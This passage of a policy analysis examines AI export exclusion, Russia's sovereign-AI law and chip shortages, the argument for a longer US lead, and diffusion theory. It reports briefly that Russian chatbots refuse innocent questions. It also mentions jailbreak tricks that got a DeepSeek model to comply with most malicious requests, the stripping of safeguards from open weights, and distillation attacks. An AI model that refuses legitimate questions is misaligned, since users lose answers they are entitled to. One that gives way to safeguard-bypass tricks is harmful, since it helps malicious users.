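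Woodward and Rogoyski find a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Russia to revive its own system, GLONASS, while China built BeiDou and Europe built Galileo. Putin's wish for a domestic model looks ordinary in this light, since even American allies paid to escape the same kind of dependence.

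Russia could more easily afford its own navigation system than its own leading language model. A navigation system is useful as long as it gives an accurate position, even if a rival's satellites are somewhat better. A language model that is not improved falls further behind every few months, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, a country that pays for a model near the frontier would have to spend four to twelve times as much two years later to keep its place.

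### What the law counts as Russian

Russia's first federal AI law is an attempt to define independence. Putin signed it on 26 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. Stricter rules on which models qualify for official status follow in March 2027. The law covers models with at least one billion parameters (weights) and creates two privileged categories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

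A "sovereign" model must stay under a Russian developer's control for its whole life and be fully reproducible. Reproducibility is the harder requirement, because a developer that starts from a downloaded Chinese model can copy and retrain it but could not recreate it from scratch without the original training data and enough chips. The rules for a "national" model are looser and allow foreign components under open licences, as long as those components remain under the Russian developer's control. Both kinds of model must run and store their data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia.

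The location rule protects fairly well against both dangers Putin described. A foreign company can't shut down a model that runs on a Russian server or see the questions users ask it. But the rule only covers where a model runs, and it doesn't give Russia the means to build a good one.

The "national" category also accepts the retrained foreign models that Vedyakhin wanted to keep out of sensitive work. Russia made a similar exception in its state register of domestic software, which from 2016 gave Russian products an advantage in government purchasing but put no limits on open-source code from abroad. The Russia Program argues that the register rewarded companies for becoming independent of particular suppliers rather than for developing anything original, and that the government took a decade to start closing the loophole. The new law creates a similar loophole for AI, probably because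 few Russian models could meet the stricter test.

Models in both categories must also pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law doesn't list forbidden questions, and the Atlantic Council expects cautious developers to make their models refuse more than the law requires. It cites a 2025 study in which Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, often refused to answer. Ryzhova found that GigaChat and Yandex's newer Alice AI refuse even innocent questions about Putin. These refusals work against the aim of independence because they give users another reason to open a foreign chatbot.

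### Chips, people and the war

Russia designs processors but cannot manufacture modern ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC made Russia's two families of server chips, Elbrus and Baikal, but stopped shipments after the invasion of Ukraine, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal processors in Taiwan. Under its industrial plan, Russia aims to master 28-nanometre production by 2030. Other countries had that technology in 2011, while the leaders in AI now use 3-nanometre chips.

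Russia still gets foreign chips, but in smaller numbers and at higher prices. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the real fall was probably smaller. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Delta Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. Its datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators, which US rules bar from export to Russia. "Unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips," the company's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, said in May 2025. Smuggling can supply some machines of this kind, but training the largest models takes thousands of chips working together for months, and a supply that passes through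 intermediaries and may stop at any time is too unreliable for that.

The Russia Program concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models on small clusters but cannot train large ones from scratch. This may be too sweeping, since Vedyakhin claims that Russia has original models, but it is plausible for models near the frontier. Russia is short of data centres as well as chips. Sberbank and the large private bank T-Bank reported in 2024 that finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg could take up to three years.

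The war has also led scientists to emigrate since 2022 and the government to cut funding for civilian research. Russia spent about 0.94% of its national income on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China. Putin acknowledges a shortage of workers and hopes AI will help fill it, but the people who left include engineers needed to build that AI.

Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that the first systems Sberbank offers abroad might be slower and less advanced than the top foreign models. He was describing his own company's product, so he probably wasn't understating its quality. The Higher School of Economics puts Russia as a whole as far behind China as behind the United States. A month before the interview, Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model.

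The lag has affected Russia's army less. Sokolov, a Ukrainian military analyst in Kyiv, says Russian engineers fit cheap drones with small AI systems that recognise objects in a camera image. The V2U drone uses an Nvidia module to find its way without satellite navigation. A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that all new drone models in the combat zone could lock on to a target and steer themselves to it, so jamming the radio link does not stop them. "All" is likely an exaggeration, but the method needs only a modest program on a commercial chip, and Russia can still buy or smuggle such chips. Exclusion from Mythos therefore has little effect on how Russia fights in Ukraine at present. It mainly harms Russia's software, research and defence of computer networks.

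### Dependence on Beijing

Chinese open-weight models help Russian developers get around most of these shortages. T-Bank built its first models by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 further on Russian text, and used Qwen 3 for the next version. The bank says that starting from an existing model saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch. The Russia Program says some models from Yandex and Sberbank are also reportedly Chinese models with extra training. This is less certain than in T-Bank's case, because T-Bank openly names the Chinese models it uses. If Sberbank's GigaChat is one of these models, Sberbank is selling the kind of product that Vedyakhin said Russia must not rely on.

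These models remove much of the dependence that Putin described. Because T-Bank holds its own copy of Qwen, neither Beijing nor Washington can shut the model off, and Alibaba cannot read what the bank's customers type.

Access to future Chinese models is less secure than access to current ones. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models, for example if someone used them in attacks on Chinese interests. Russian developers would keep the last version they had and fall further behind with each new release elsewhere. This loss would be slower than in 2022, when departures left companies without support within months. Developers would have time to look for another supplier, but the only others near the frontier are American.

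Putin's worry about values also applies to Chinese models. DeepSeek's popular models, for example, follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. A developer can change what a model says about Ukraine or the Kremlin by training it further on Russian text, but may not notice everything that remains from the original, because the weights don't come with a list of what the model learned.

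Hardware ties Russia to China more tightly, because chips wear out and a growing service needs more of them. It also leaves Russia exposed to American pressure. Moscow explored moving production of its Elbrus and Baikal processors to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, which were unwilling because they feared American sanctions. The Russia Program warns that Washington will lose its technological leverage over Moscow if Russia builds on Chinese technology, and recommends that the United States release its own open models for Russian civilian developers. The manufacturers' response weakens that warning, because it suggests that Washington would keep some influence over Russia's chip supply even if it could no longer withdraw software, as long as Chinese companies value access to American markets and technology more than Russian orders.

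A Russian user of Qwen is therefore less dependent on any foreign state than a user of ChatGPT, and the remaining dependence is mostly on China. China did not need to plan this dependence. K2 Cyber Security, a Russian security firm, found in 2024 that for 30% of companies, officially replacing foreign software had in practice meant switching from Western products to Chinese ones.

Sberbank is offering Russian AI to governments in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own systems but cannot afford to build them. The models perform less well, but Sberbank promises a lower price and easier adaptation to local needs. The new law makes such exports a national goal, but the Atlantic Council observes that it leaves open whether a buyer would get a copy of the model or only access to servers in Russia. A buyer with only access would face the same risk of a shutdown from abroad that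 Putin described in November, and Russian law would give the Kremlin extensive powers over the buyer's data.

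## The case for exclusion: a longer US lead protects democracies and gives them leverage

The American case for exclusion is mostly about China. Many Russian developers build on Chinese open-weight models, so whatever slows China's labs will slow them too. Anthropic makes the fullest case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper released on 14 May, five weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. It argues that the United States and its allies should extend their lead over China and have little time to do so. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wants the longest possible lead, mainly because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent values the lead as a bargaining advantage. Jacob Helberg, under secretary of state for economic affairs, has defended even the June order that shut out US allies.

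### Anthropic's premises

Anthropic's first argument for a longer US lead is about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which limits how much these governments can control. Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit. It also expects the countries that build the most advanced systems to set the rules for their use, and it wants elected governments to set them.

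Anthropic then argues that frontier models will shape military strength. China's army already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Advanced models should also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials, so a lead in AI would grow into a lead in other technologies that matter for security.

This argument depends on how quickly governments can use new models, because a lead of one or two years is worth little if an army needs ten years to make use of one. Anthropic claims that a government can put a new ability into the field "in weeks, not years", but the support for this is thin. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, traces the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the time needed to develop and test military equipment has shrunk to weeks. Quick changes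 to a drone don't show that a whole army can reorganise around AI, and Ding thinks that such technologies take decades to transform armies. The claim is more convincing for hacking, because an intelligence agency can start searching for software flaws as soon as it has the model. Defenders can be quick too, and the developers of Firefox used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

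The next premise is that China lacks compute. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but doubts that these can make up for a shortage of advanced chips. Better algorithms let a lab do more with each chip, but finding them takes many experiments, which also require chips. As models take over more of the research, the country with more compute should pull further ahead.

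On this view, Chinese labs have stayed close only because they smuggle chips, rent them abroad and distill American models. Anthropic thinks that if Washington closed these routes, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In May it said the existing lead was "at least several months".

Exclusion from models is one part of Anthropic's larger plan. A Chinese lab that can use the best American model can train on its outputs and use it to help with research, so Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and government support for selling American AI to the rest of the world.

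### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic illustrates the choice with two hypothetical futures. In the first, Washington has closed the gaps, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab makes an advance in 2028 as large as Mythos Preview, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. Defenders in democracies use that time to secure their networks and reduce China's access to them. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies find customers only in a small group of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who strengthen it by enlarging the market for American AI and helping to set the rules for its use. Beijing becomes more willing to cooperate on AI governance and trade.

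In the second future, Washington has done nothing or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its army. Chinese military hackers gain access to more infrastructure in the US and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries. The models they run there are weaker than American ones but cheaper and good enough.

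Anthropic treats adoption inconsistently in this argument. If a government can field a new ability within weeks, slow adoption should rarely hold anyone back for long. But in the second future, China gains the advantage despite weaker models because it adopts AI faster. Both could be true if armies adopted AI quickly and economies slowly, but Anthropic expects faster adoption to give China a military advantage too.

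Ding objects that there are more than two possible futures. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet failed to spread democracy to China, Russia and Iran. He also doubts that the world will divide into American and Chinese systems. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic's most concrete argument is that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This assumes that the lab would have shared the model with the state. Ding sees some validity in that assumption, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply to what a lab's model can find. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report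 and which flaws count. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

The scenario Anthropic imagines is close to what Zhou Hongyi says has already happened to China. Anyone alarmed by that scenario should expect Beijing to be alarmed by the real Mythos, unless they believe a democracy will use it with more restraint. Anthropic believes this, but Beijing is unlikely to, especially since the National Security Agency reportedly uses Mythos against adversaries.

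### A head start for defenders

McGuire's argument does not depend on when transformative AI arrives. In *China's own Mythos is coming*, an April opinion piece in the Financial Times, he estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind and concluded that the United States had that long to secure its digital infrastructure. Defenders who get a better model first can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers with a similar model can exploit them. A longer lead gives banks, hospitals and power grids more time to make these repairs.

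He expected the lead to grow to 18 months or more if Washington stopped all exports of AI chips to China, blocked Chinese companies from using advanced chips through the cloud, and denied them access to American models. He also wanted action against smuggling and an end to sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. Because every new model can find new flaws, the work of securing systems would never end.

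The lead had not grown by the end of July. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman and McGuire discuss Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model that a joint US-British assessment placed about six months behind American models in cyber abilities. McGuire thought China was staying six to eight months behind. This doesn't refute his forecast, because Washington had not yet taken most of the steps he recommended. It did not restrict Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres until November.

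The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's, doubts that a lead of a few months matters much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he argued that countries may differ by more than three to six months in how quickly they put a model to use in companies or armies. McGuire agreed that the size of the lead matters, but said that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months. He added that even a small lead has some value, because without one, a country that adopts the technology more slowly would be behind. In his view, then, the largest benefits of exclusion depend on making the lead much longer than it is.

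### Rivals only, or allies too

Anthropic writes about a lead for "democracies" and wants allies to buy American AI. McGuire also refers to both American and allied security, and his proposed ban on access to models would target China. But his proposals would also burden companies in friendly countries. He wants to require export licences for large chip orders anywhere in the world, to stop smugglers who buy through third countries.

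Helberg defends a broader form of exclusion. He runs Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China out of AI supply chains. Twenty-two other countries and the European Union have joined it. *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (Seth, 2026) reports that Helberg defended the June order by saying the administration wanted to prevent cyberattacks on vital systems in the United States and allied countries. He described the order as part of working out how to release the models safely.

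Because the order barred all foreigners, it denied allies a tool for protecting the systems that Helberg said the order was meant to protect. His reasoning makes more sense as a precaution against misuse than as a way to extend a national lead, because someone could misuse a model from Berlin or Beijing. But nationality is a poor guide to that risk, since the order did not bar Americans, and an American criminal could have got around Fable 5's safeguards just as easily.

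Ten days after the order, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the restrictions were undermining American cybersecurity and that the administration needed a strategy that kept allies on board. The restrictions are especially damaging to Anthropic's first scenario, in which allies strengthen the American lead by building on American AI, because governments that have lost access to a model overnight have a reason to look for another supplier. Anthropic had also limited allies' access before Washington did, when it first chose who could use Mythos Preview.

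### What a lead buys in talks with Beijing

Bessent makes the strongest claims about leverage. In Beijing on 14 May, the day Anthropic published its paper, he said that the United States and China could have "wholesome discussions" on AI because the United States was in the lead. He doubted that the talks would be the same if China were equally far ahead (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). In June he called China getting ahead "the biggest risk", greater than the risks to safety or jobs, and concluded that "we have to stay ahead" to keep Beijing talking (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

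The talks have made some progress. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is hard to know how much of this the lead achieved. Bessent was describing China's motives, while the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "two leading AI powers" needed to work together. An alert channel helps both countries, so China might have agreed to it without any pressure. The talks also began when the lead was short. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The talks don't show that a two-year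 lead would get Beijing to concede more.

McGuire gives a reason to think it might not. Mallaby suggested to him that the United States could have offered China joint control over the spread of AI in return for help keeping it from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire replied that Biden officials had considered this and rejected it. They thought they could get a lasting American advantage, which he considers far safer than joint control. They also doubted that China would cooperate in good faith, because Beijing sees arms control as something the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War. If he is right, a China that has fallen further behind may be even more suspicious of an American offer. But Mallaby had just visited China and found academics and company heads more open to discussing AI safety than this account implies.

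McGuire still favours talks on narrow dangers. He cites the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States kept its technology out of the Soviet nuclear programme but eventually shared information about these locks, because both sides wanted to prevent theft and unauthorised launches. The precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on safety while they compete, but not that one side has to be far ahead first.

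### Whether a longer lead makes AI safer

Anthropic also argues that a close race is dangerous in itself. If Chinese labs are level with or just behind American ones, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of falling behind. A comfortable US lead would relieve that pressure.

Most of the evidence Anthropic offers concerns the safety practices of Chinese labs. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. When US government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights openly, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. This evidence is a reason to prefer that American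 labs lead, but it doesn't show that a close race makes labs careless.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives more direct support with a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

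A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. This means the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and can choose complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

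With a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Doubling the lead to 0.5 removes the danger, as Anthropic's argument would suggest. But if the measures that double the lead also double enmity to 1, the chance of disaster returns to 50%. In this model, exclusion makes AI safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

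Exclusion may well increase hostility. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would continue if he stopped. In the translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), he adds that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He is only one engineer, but his post spread widely, and a strong dislike of seeing a particular rival win fits the model's definition of enmity.

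Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites a different result from the same paper. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team takes precautions because it expects to win, while a weak team takes more risks. When capability matters much more to winning than risk-taking does, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins, so more competitors can reduce the danger. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the lead. Ding could have argued more strongly from the same case that holding back a rival doesn't make the leader more careful, because a leader that can't see how far ahead it is bases its precautions on its own capability. AI companies today have partial knowledge of their rivals' capabilities, because they can test each other's released models but not the ones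 still in development.

The model also assumes that the race ends when one team builds the first powerful AI, while Anthropic says that competition with China has no finish line. If the contest continues, a country with a year's lead that spends six months on extra testing still has six months left. The lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and the Trump administration has shown little willingness to do so. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in May Bessent said he did not want to "stifle innovation", according to Lawder (2026). Anthropic predicted that governments in a close race would reason like this, but Trump did so while the United States was ahead. Anthropic could reply that the lead was still too short.

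American companies would also continue to race each other. In Anthropic's first scenario, all the labs at the frontier are American, so holding China back would not widen the gap between the top two. It might still help indirectly, because the US government could impose the same safety rules on all of them with less fear that China would overtake them. Ding argues that tighter chip controls would make China less likely to cooperate on verifying AI agreements through equipment built into the chips, which some researchers hope to do. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

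### Anthropic's interest and its doubts

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and could copy less from its models, and Washington would help sell American AI abroad. The cheap Chinese models that win customers in the second scenario would take business from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the company published the paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

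Anthropic's self-interest does not fully explain its support for exclusion, because the company also gives up sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers. Biden officials, who had no model to sell, reached a similar view in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. However, McGuire was one of those officials and is now defending a policy he worked on. Ding also has a stake, since his book argues that new technologies spread slowly. He suspects that Anthropic's paper met little criticism because many of the people best able to judge it work for the company or hope to.

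Anthropic calls estimates of the current lead "necessarily uncertain" and accepts that better models will not be enough if China adopts AI faster. But it gives no probability for either of its scenarios, and in the first, Beijing's only response to a growing gap is to become more cooperative.

Ding also points out that the timetable has moved. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, whereas the paper predicts transformative AI by 2028. Ding jokes that such AI is always two years away. This is a fair criticism of a paper that calls for Washington to act this year, but it weakens the argument about hacking less, because Mythos already exists.

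## The case that a lead in models shifts power slowly or little

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's paper, has a theory of national power that gives little weight to who has the best model in a particular year. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, which have uses in most parts of an economy, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. He argues that they raise a country's power through decades of diffusion, as they spread from their inventors into ordinary use, and that the country that spreads them most widely gains most, even if another country invented them. If AI follows this pattern, China could go without the best American model for some months and lose very little.

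Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by entering a few new industries first and taking most of the profits. The central claim of Ding's book, according to the IMF review *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), is that long-run growth comes from broad adoption across many sectors.

### Machine tools and the American rise

The United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy in the late nineteenth century, even though Germany dominated chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the time. American textile mills still bought most of their dyes from German companies in 1914. Germany's lead in chemistry was not enough to make it the leading industrial economy.

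Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to the same size every time. British engineers had invented several of the basic machines. American gunmakers were producing weapons with interchangeable parts by the 1850s, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and finally cars adopted the method over the next half-century. Each industry had to redesign its products around standard parts and find people who could set up and repair the machines. American colleges and technical schools trained many mechanical engineers, and Ding thinks this broad supply of ordinary skill mattered more than any single invention. He explains Britain's earlier rise in much the same way.

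In AI, the equivalent group would be the programmers who connect a model to a hospital's records or a factory's stock system, and a country can train them using last year's model. The history leaves room for doubt, though. Germany also overtook Britain in manufacturing before 1914, so leading in chemistry may have helped it. The United States had a huge home market and cheap resources as well as engineers.

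### Electricity took decades to change armies

In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe extended the theory to armies. They tested it on electricity because people often compare AI to it.

The electrification of factories shows why diffusion is slow. An early factory ran its machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors supplied just under 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899. They supplied 55% by 1919, but productivity didn't jump until the 1920s.

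Armed forces were about as slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888 and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its global radio network was still patchy in 1914. Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

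Hardly anyone foresaw the main uses of electricity in war. Popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Yet electricity changed war mostly through communication, and Ding now adds transport and logistics. Electrical instruments also improved weapons by letting one director aim and fire all of a battleship's heavy guns together, and electric factories built more weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by the end.

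Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia, which in 1904 became the first country to jam an enemy's radio in battle but had little electrical industry. At Tannenberg ten years later, its army had so little signalling equipment and skill in encryption that the Germans could read its marching orders. They captured 100,000 men. Russia's submarines came much closer to matching Britain's, so conservative officers or general poverty can't fully explain its weakness in electrical technology. A submarine fleet needs a small group of specialists, whereas electricity needed trained people throughout the armed forces and industry.

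Being first with one application therefore gave Russia no lasting advantage. But the same history offers some support for export controls. Russian electrical firms relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make their own when the war stopped imports. Losing this equipment for years hurt a country that was already behind. The American chip rule of November 2026 resembles that loss more than exclusion from Mythos does.

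Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. If AI followed electricity's timetable, it would not have its main effect on armies until around the 2050s. They treat this as a rough guide because it rests on a single case and some evidence suggests that newer technologies raise productivity sooner.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding believes that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) presents the Soviet Union as a precedent. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and Americans worried that it was producing twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One comparison of several countries across nine fields ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering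 new technologies and worst at adopting them. Soviet productivity growth was already slowing in the 1970s.

Ding cites an index of access to and use of information technology that ranked China 83rd in the world, 67 places below the United States. He also found that 29 universities in China could train ordinary AI engineers in 2020 and 2021, compared with 159 in the United States. In his 2026 reply to Anthropic, published in ChinAI, he added that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. ChinaTalk's *The Political Economy of China's Cloud* gives part of the reason. Chinese firms spent only 2% of their revenue on information technology, half the global average, according to a 2014 McKinsey report. Chinese cloud companies also earn most of their money from basic computing infrastructure, which does less than more advanced services to change how customers work.

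Some of this evidence is old or crude. A university passed Ding's test if it employed one researcher with one paper at a leading AI conference, which is a poor measure of how many engineers it trains. Low cloud use matters less when a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* reports that Chinese companies do this to save money and keep their data in closed internal systems. They may get worse tools as a result. The delivery company Meituan encourages its staff to use its own model, which many people consider inferior.

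If the deficit is real, exclusion does not affect China's main weakness, and Beijing would gain less from full access to American models than Washington fears.

### What a few months of exclusion would cost

Anthropic claims that a government can field a new ability within weeks. Ding's reply relies partly on an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor work by the AI. Their main job became designing the agents' working environment, specifying the agents' incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding argues that if three engineers at an AI company had to change their jobs this much, a whole army or economy will need a long time to adapt. But the example also helps Anthropic's case, because the team did reorganise and build the product.

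Ding thinks AI may not affect national power for ten years or more. If so, a rival that gets each model six months late would lose only a small part of the time it needs to put AI to use. Ding has also warned that chip controls may push China to build its own advanced chips and move supply chains beyond US control. Over ten years, those changes could hurt the United States more than briefly delaying a rival would help it.

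American companies may also lose customers because of exclusion. Kitson (2026) wrote in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, during the June restrictions, that the start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. Coinbase and Shopify were also using Chinese open-weight models. All three wanted to cut costs, so the restrictions were not their main reason for using Chinese models. But the restrictions give foreign companies a second reason to switch to models that Washington can't turn off.

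By September, the six most-used models on a global ranking were all Chinese, according to a report by the China Internet Network Information Center described in Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The centre is an official Chinese body. Heavy use of cheap models may not bring in much money, but it could bring influence, because developers who build on Chinese models have a reason to keep using them.

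### Routes that need little adoption

Ding concedes that AI could break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development. A model can write code and run experiments for its successor. Only a few laboratories would have to adopt AI for this purpose, and they already organise their work around it.

Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind American labs and both advance at the same speed. The American labs then build a model that doubles their speed, and the Chinese labs build an equivalent six months later. In those six months, the American labs make as much progress as they used to make in a year. The Chinese labs are still six months behind in time, but the gap in ability between the two countries' models has doubled. If the Chinese labs never get such a model, the gap keeps growing. The claim that a lag of a few months matters little therefore depends on progress staying at roughly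 the same pace.

AI could also spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rebuild their production lines to get the full benefit of electric motors, but an AI that reads the same messages and uses the same software as an employee could take over a job with less disruption. Someone would still have to give it access to records, check its work and take responsibility for its mistakes, so adoption might take years, though not necessarily decades.

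Hacking requires the least change, because an intelligence agency already has targets and trained staff and can put a better model to work at once. A model used for hacking is more like the submarine than like electricity. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913. The National Security Agency moved much faster with Mythos, and was already testing it about a month after the announcement.

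Ding's theory barely addresses this route. Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his testimony mainly concerned economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. His work on electricity also shows how much a narrow advantage in intelligence can matter. In the First World War, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, a German diplomatic message, and its disclosure helped bring the United States into the war.

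### What companies and armies have done so far

Companies have adopted AI much faster than they adopted electric motors, but most don't yet use it deeply. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is about 4% of a 40-hour week, close to the share of American factory power that came from electric motors in 1899. The two measures are very different, but both suggest an early stage of adoption. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

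These results support Ding's argument, but the survey came before Mythos, and later figures show large companies adopting AI faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

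*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that the share of companies that use AI also depends on what researchers count. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that 55.9% of the American companies in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026, but paying for a product doesn't show that a company has changed how it works.

Comparing the United States with China is harder still. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives the official Chinese count for June, which is more than half the population. Microsoft estimated that 33.0% of working-age Americans used AI in the second quarter, ranking the country 21st in the world, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The two figures cover different groups and come from different methods, so they don't prove that China is ahead. The American ranking supports Ding's distinction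 between inventing a technology and adopting it, but it is some evidence against his view that the United States is the better adopter.

The Chinese total also does not show how people use AI. Three-quarters of users ask it questions, which may do little for the economy. But Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, reports that people used AI office tools more than twice as often as a year before.

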